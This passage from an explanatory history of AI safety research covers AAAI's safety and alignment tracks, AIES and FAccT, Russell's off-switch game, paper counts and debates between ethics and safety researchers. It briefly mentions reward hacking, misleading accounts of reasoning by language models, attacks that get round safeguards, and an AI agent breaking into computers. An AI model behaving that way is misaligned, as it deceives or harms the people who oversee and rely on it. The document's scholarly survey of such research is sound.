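Dietterich also criticised his fellow computer scientists' habit of stating problems as something to maximise. The best answer to such a problem often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. For example, if a program's model sets a bridge's limit at 40 tonnes, the program will send a 40-tonne lorry across, and the bridge may collapse if the true limit is 39. One remedy is to imagine an opponent who can change the figures by a limited amount. If the opponent can lower the limit by 2 tonnes, the program will send only 38 tonnes across.

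He also proposed combining several methods in case one fails. He described SATzilla, a program that examines a logic problem and chooses which of several solvers to use. Given up to 20 minutes for each of 1,490 problems, SATzilla solved 92%, while the best single solver he compared it with solved 80%.

Ideas like these made robustness easy for AAAI's members to accept, because many already worked on such methods. But they also show how hard it is to decide what counts as safety research. SATzilla's designers built it for a competition, and its higher score is an ordinary improvement in performance, which a researcher worried about losing control of AI might not call safety research.

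### AIES and FAccT

Walsh (2017) edited the papers from a third workshop, held in San Francisco, as *AI, Ethics, and Society*. After that workshop, AAAI and ACM started a conference on the subject. It first met in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018 (AIES, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2018). Its sponsors included FLI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, IBM, DeepMind's ethics unit and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

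The first evening's event, listed in AIES's *Panels* (2018), was a public discussion of "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The main programme included a talk by the Harvard economist Richard Freeman on AI and jobs. The organisers evidently considered both existential risk and unemployment to be within the conference's scope. The conference sold out, with over 300 people registered, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

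Another conference, now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), first met in New York later that month. It grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning and has concentrated on harms such as biased decisions about loans, jobs and policing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AIES had published 833 papers and FAccT 937 by July 2025.

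Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. Safety researchers publish at the big machine learning conferences, in workshops, on their laboratories' websites and on forums such as LessWrong. Posting online lets them share results quickly, but a forum post counts for little in an application for a professorship, and people outside the community may never see it. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) complained that researchers were publishing many interesting ideas only in blogs and blog comments, which made others more likely to reinvent them.

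### An alignment track at AAAI

AAAI's own conference took several more years to give safety a track:

| Conference | Venue for safety research | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Workshops | Ethical and social effects of AI |
| 2023 | Special Track on Safe and Robust AI, and a workshop called SafeAI | Safety and robustness of AI-based systems |
| 2024 | Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | The same, with responsibility added |
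| 2025 and 2026 | Special Track on AI Alignment | Keeping AI systems' goals and actions in line with human values |

The first track was close in subject to Dietterich's address. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* warned that many algorithms already in use could not guarantee safety and handled uncertainty badly, which could lead to "catastrophic failures". SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* describes the workshop as covering safety engineering, ethical design, regulation and standards. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* widened the track's subject the following year.

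AAAI's conference organisers started a safety track on their own initiative, and it first ran in February 2023. AAAI's leaders then asked for conference tracks on responsibility and ethics in their letter of April 2023.

The name changed to alignment with AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* for the 2025 conference. *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes AAAI's reason for the 2026 track: "as we begin to build more and more capable AI systems", people must make sure that the systems' goals match human values. This concern about growing capability is much closer to the narrow definition of safety than AAAI's justification for a track in 2023, which was the weaknesses of AI systems.

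Papers for the 2026 track went through an ordinary review. Authors submitted them by 1 August 2025, and AAAI announced the first rejections on 12 September. The remaining authors could answer their reviewers in October and received the final decision on 8 November. AAAI reported that the main track alone received nearly 29,000 papers, too many to match to suitable reviewers by hand, which makes specialist reviewers especially useful.

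The new name did not restrict the track to work on very capable systems. One of the first accepted papers listed in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) is about making AI easier to explain, which researchers also pursue for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

### The award to Stuart Russell

On 15 January 2025, AAAI gave Stuart Russell its Award for Artificial Intelligence for the Benefit of Humanity, which came with $25,000. AAAI (2025) credited him with work on the foundations of "provably beneficial AI" and with "leadership in creating the field of AI safety".

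The award recognised Russell's alternative to the assumption, held by most AI researchers since the 1950s, that a system has a fixed objective to pursue. In what he calls an assistance game, the system's only aim is to further people's interests, but it is uncertain what those interests are. It therefore has a reason to ask, and to let people switch it off.

In a simple version, a robot is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. It has three options:

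| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |

The third option, letting the owner decide, is best because the owner will allow the action only if it is worth having. More generally, if the action is worth *U*, this option has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than the expected value of acting or switching off.

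This result depends on an owner who knows what they want and makes the right choice. An owner who is tired or misinformed may stop a good action or allow a bad one. The benefit also disappears if the robot is certain of *U*, because it then has no reason to defer to the owner, even when it is wrong. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet shown how to make a large language model behave like the robot in the example.

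AAAI named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and Nick Bostrom as people who had noticed the underlying problem. It did not mention Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute was working on it years before Russell took it up. Crediting Russell with "creating the field" is therefore generous, though he probably did more than anyone to make the subject acceptable to other professors.

The award is still good evidence of AAAI's official attitude, because one of the society's committees chose the recipient. In 2018 AAAI told the US government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. In 2025 it gave the award for work on the danger that a highly capable, misaligned system would probably cause an "irreversible situation".

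### A society for safety and ethics

Safety researchers also have a society, which they share with ethics researchers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), with Russell as its president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. AAAI reported that 700 people attended in person and many more online, over twice the registration at the first AIES. IASEAI held its February 2026 conference at UNESCO's headquarters, also in Paris.

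The association's mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Hardly any current system has such a guarantee, but engineers in aviation or nuclear power would recognise the standard. It applies equally to a biased hiring program and to an AI agent that breaks into other computers.

IASEAI is much younger than AAAI and does not have its journals, fellowships or long list of conferences. Young researchers still need papers at the older venues to get a job. But IASEAI can bring people together and represent them, which neither AIES nor a track at AAAI was set up to do.

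### How many AI papers are about safety

In her introduction to the 2025 report, Francesca Rossi wrote that ethics and safety had become central themes at all major AI conferences. Counts of papers suggest a more modest role for safety. In one of the most recent counts to cover all AI research, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI articles. That is within the 1–3% that Bengio and his co-authors estimated, and far below the one in eight that Strauss and colleagues found among papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities.

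The observatory used a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to sort articles by their titles and abstracts. Because the safety category is so small, even a low error rate can greatly distort the count. Suppose 2,000 out of 100,000 AI papers are about safety, and a classifier finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the other 98,000. The count will be 2,980, almost 50% too high.

Keyword searches can also miss relevant papers. For an earlier count, Juric and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on 11 topics, including fairness, privacy, interpretability and value alignment. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. This limited irrelevant results but did not show how many relevant papers they had missed. They dropped verification as a topic because they found no search terms that worked for it.

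Juric and colleagues found a large increase in safety research from 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico letter and FLI's grants. But interpretability contributed more than any other topic, and they thought near-term uses in fields such as transport and medicine were driving much of the growth. Interruptibility (whether people can stop a system) and reward hacking (a system earning its reward in an unintended way) received much less attention. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, so many of the researchers counted probably didn't think of their work as AI safety.

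### Boundary work

In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists mark off science from other activities. He argued that they draw the line differently depending on whom they want to keep out. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and tested its claims against facts when he was distinguishing it from the work of the clergy. Engineers were useful too, so he set scientists apart from them by stressing that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake.

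Gieryn thought scientists had practical reasons for drawing such lines. They might want to take over a subject from another group, keep rivals away from money and prestige, or protect their own work from outside interference. Scientists can draw these lines honestly. Tyndall probably believed both of his descriptions, and a field that accepted everything would have no standards.

AI researchers have disagreed about which concerns count as legitimate safety research. Dietterich called fears of self-aware machines science fiction but treated bugs and cyberattacks as scientific problems. Some safety researchers exclude work on biased algorithms because it has little to do with catastrophe, and some ethics researchers dismiss forecasts of superintelligence as speculation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the present dispute as a struggle over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues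 confer status and which problems deserve funding.

The award to Russell can also be read this way. AAAI credited a respected professor with creating the field, which made AI safety part of computer science and left out much of its earlier history on web forums.

### How two communities formed

In AAAI's 2025 report, Vincent Conitzer and Russell described how people worried about AI had split into two communities. One asked what would happen if machines became more capable than people at everything. Its members clashed with academic AI researchers, who disliked speculation. The other dealt with immediate harms and found "a bit more support" in universities, which led to conferences such as AIES and FAccT.

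Some people in the second community distrusted talk of the future partly because they suspected companies of emphasising extreme dangers to make their products seem important and to divert attention from harm they were already causing. Conitzer and Russell doubted that a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity. But they accepted that immediate harms deserve attention, and that a sense of inevitability might prevent any effective response.

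They called the division "an artificial schism" that would do little to address either side's concerns. They pointed out that the two communities had long worked together against autonomous weapons, and that some problems, such as recommendation systems that spread conspiracy theories, belong to both.

Russell was hardly neutral, since he leads one of the organisations trying to end the split. "Artificial" is also a little too strong, because people can agree that both kinds of harm matter and still disagree about which should get the next grant from a limited budget, or the next law.

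AAAI's members seem to want more contact between the two communities. Among those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on ethics and safety, 55.63% thought the communities should coordinate more effectively, and 76.25% chose joint conferences as a good way to encourage collaboration. Nearly 58% were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research. One respondent was frustrated that graduating students did "exactly the opposite of what the world needs". These respondents chose the topic themselves, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most.

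### The critics' case

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed criticism of safety research as a community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They argued that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) and the study of existential risk were foundational to the field. They examined four activities through which its members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research itself, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another.

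Support for AI safety research could become circular. A student reads about existential risk on a forum, gets advice from a career service that shares the forum's outlook, and wins a prize or grant from a donor who shares it too. People on the forum then cite the student's research as evidence that the problem is serious. No one outside this circle has to be persuaded. In 2022, for instance, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Sceptics could enter, but the fund had chosen the question and would judge the answers.

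Every scientific field has some of this circularity. Physicists, for example, train other physicists, review their papers and give them prizes. But physicists have many independent funders and can test their ideas with experiments, while safety research began with few funders and with questions about machines that did not yet exist. The criticism is weaker now than it was in 2015 because researchers can experiment on capable models, but the field still depends on a few donors.

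The other main complaint is that speculation about AI's future draws attention away from its present harms. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at FAccT. They argued that language models string together likely words without understanding them, absorb prejudice from their training data and consume a great deal of energy. When the pause letter of March 2023 cited their paper, they published a reply objecting to being distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". The harms they said were already happening included exploited workers, data taken without permission and power concentrated in a few companies. They wanted rules requiring companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them.

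Bender and her co-authors were right that the harms they listed were real and that the letter gave them little space. Their description of language models as "parrots" has held up less well, since a system that proves famous conjectures is doing more than the word suggests. But this does not weaken their demand for accountability, because a more capable system can do more harm to workers and to people it misjudges.

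### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about different dangers.

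In all the experiments, participants started out much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. If worry were a fixed quantity, their worry about immediate harms should have fallen.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, since the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance. But a few headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and most critics are more concerned about lawmakers, journalists and funders than about the public's feelings. A reader can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, whereas a Senate committee with a three-hour hearing has to choose its witnesses. If it invites two people to discuss superintelligence, it has less time for someone wrongly arrested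 because of face recognition.

Testing the stronger version would require a record of how committees, newspapers and grant-makers divided their time and money before and after extinction became a prominent subject in 2023. Even with that record, a smaller share for present harms might still mean more time and money in total, because the whole subject of AI grew so quickly.

### What the papers are about

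In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University checked the critics' account of safety research against 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They found that much of the work dealt with practical problems in existing systems, such as making them resistant to attack and easier to interpret. They argued that tying safety to existential risk could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and lead people who doubt that risk to resist useful precautions.

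This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks safety research consists of speculation. It answers Ahmed and colleagues less directly, because they studied a community that does much of its work on forums and in private organisations. A review of mostly peer-reviewed papers will miss a good deal of that work.

The 2026 paper partly addresses this objection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers from 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, MIRI and Redwood Research, and from individual researchers, but left out blog posts. This brought the safety collection to 1,780 papers, nearly four fifths of them new. Robustness was still the most common kind of method. They compared the safety collection with all 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT.

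They drew up lists of 60 risks studied in ethics and 56 studied in safety. One researcher then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned each paper to up to three categories. Papers on discrimination and exclusion dominated the ethics collection, while safety papers most often dealt with badly designed or badly specified systems.

Ethics researchers and safety researchers each had subjects that the other group rarely studied. Ethics researchers studied AI's harm to the environment, software that manages workers, and what people can do when an automated system turns them down. Safety researchers studied attackers who tamper with a system's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, and language models that give misleading accounts of their reasoning. Ethics researchers also often involved the people affected by AI in their research, which safety researchers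 almost never did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both groups studied, often for different reasons:

| Shared subject | Typical interest in ethics | Typical interest in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Explanations that people can act on | Understanding and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Unclear requirements | Misunderstandings between people and AI | Systems whose abilities nobody has specified correctly |
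| Benchmarks | Measuring fairness | Measuring robustness and dangerous abilities |
| Governance | Deciding who is liable | Keeping systems reliable throughout their use |
| Training data | Where it came from and who owns it | What a model memorises and learns to do |
| Changing conditions | A system becoming unfair to a new population | A system failing on unfamiliar inputs |
| Malicious use | Impersonation and unethical commands | Attacks that get around a model's safeguards |

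For example, a bank might use AI to decide on loans. An ethics researcher would want a rejected applicant to learn that paying off a credit card would change the decision. A safety researcher would want to look inside the model to check that it reached its decision the way its explanation describes. That check could reveal that the explanation given to the applicant was false, so the two researchers have a reason to work together.

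Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the meaning of abstracts from the two fields, using a program that represents each abstract as a list of numbers. The fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They warned that part of the recent change could come from researchers writing with the same AI tools, which makes their prose more similar.

Another weakness of the method is that one person assigned all the categories, and someone with different views might have found more or less overlap. The two collections also depend on where papers appeared. AIES had existential-risk organisations among its first sponsors and has always been open to work on long-term dangers, so some of the "ethics" papers may be safety papers submitted to an ethics conference. That would exaggerate the overlap, though it would also suggest that the boundary between ethics and safety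 was never very firm.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two groups to work on shared problems while being open about where they disagree. They distinguish this from attacking each other, avoiding the subject, or sharing a conference without meaningful discussion. The last is a risk for the joint conferences that some respondents to AAAI's survey hoped would help, since holding separate fairness and alignment sessions at the same meeting may give an appearance of unity without changing anyone's research.

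Cooperation will not resolve every disagreement between ethics researchers and safety researchers. If a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine it for bias without asking permission, but criminals can also remove its safeguards. The two groups could agree on both facts and still give a government opposite advice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not say how to settle such cases. They also concede that by looking for common ground they may have underrated open conflict, which can be useful when a compromise would let companies appear responsible without changing much.
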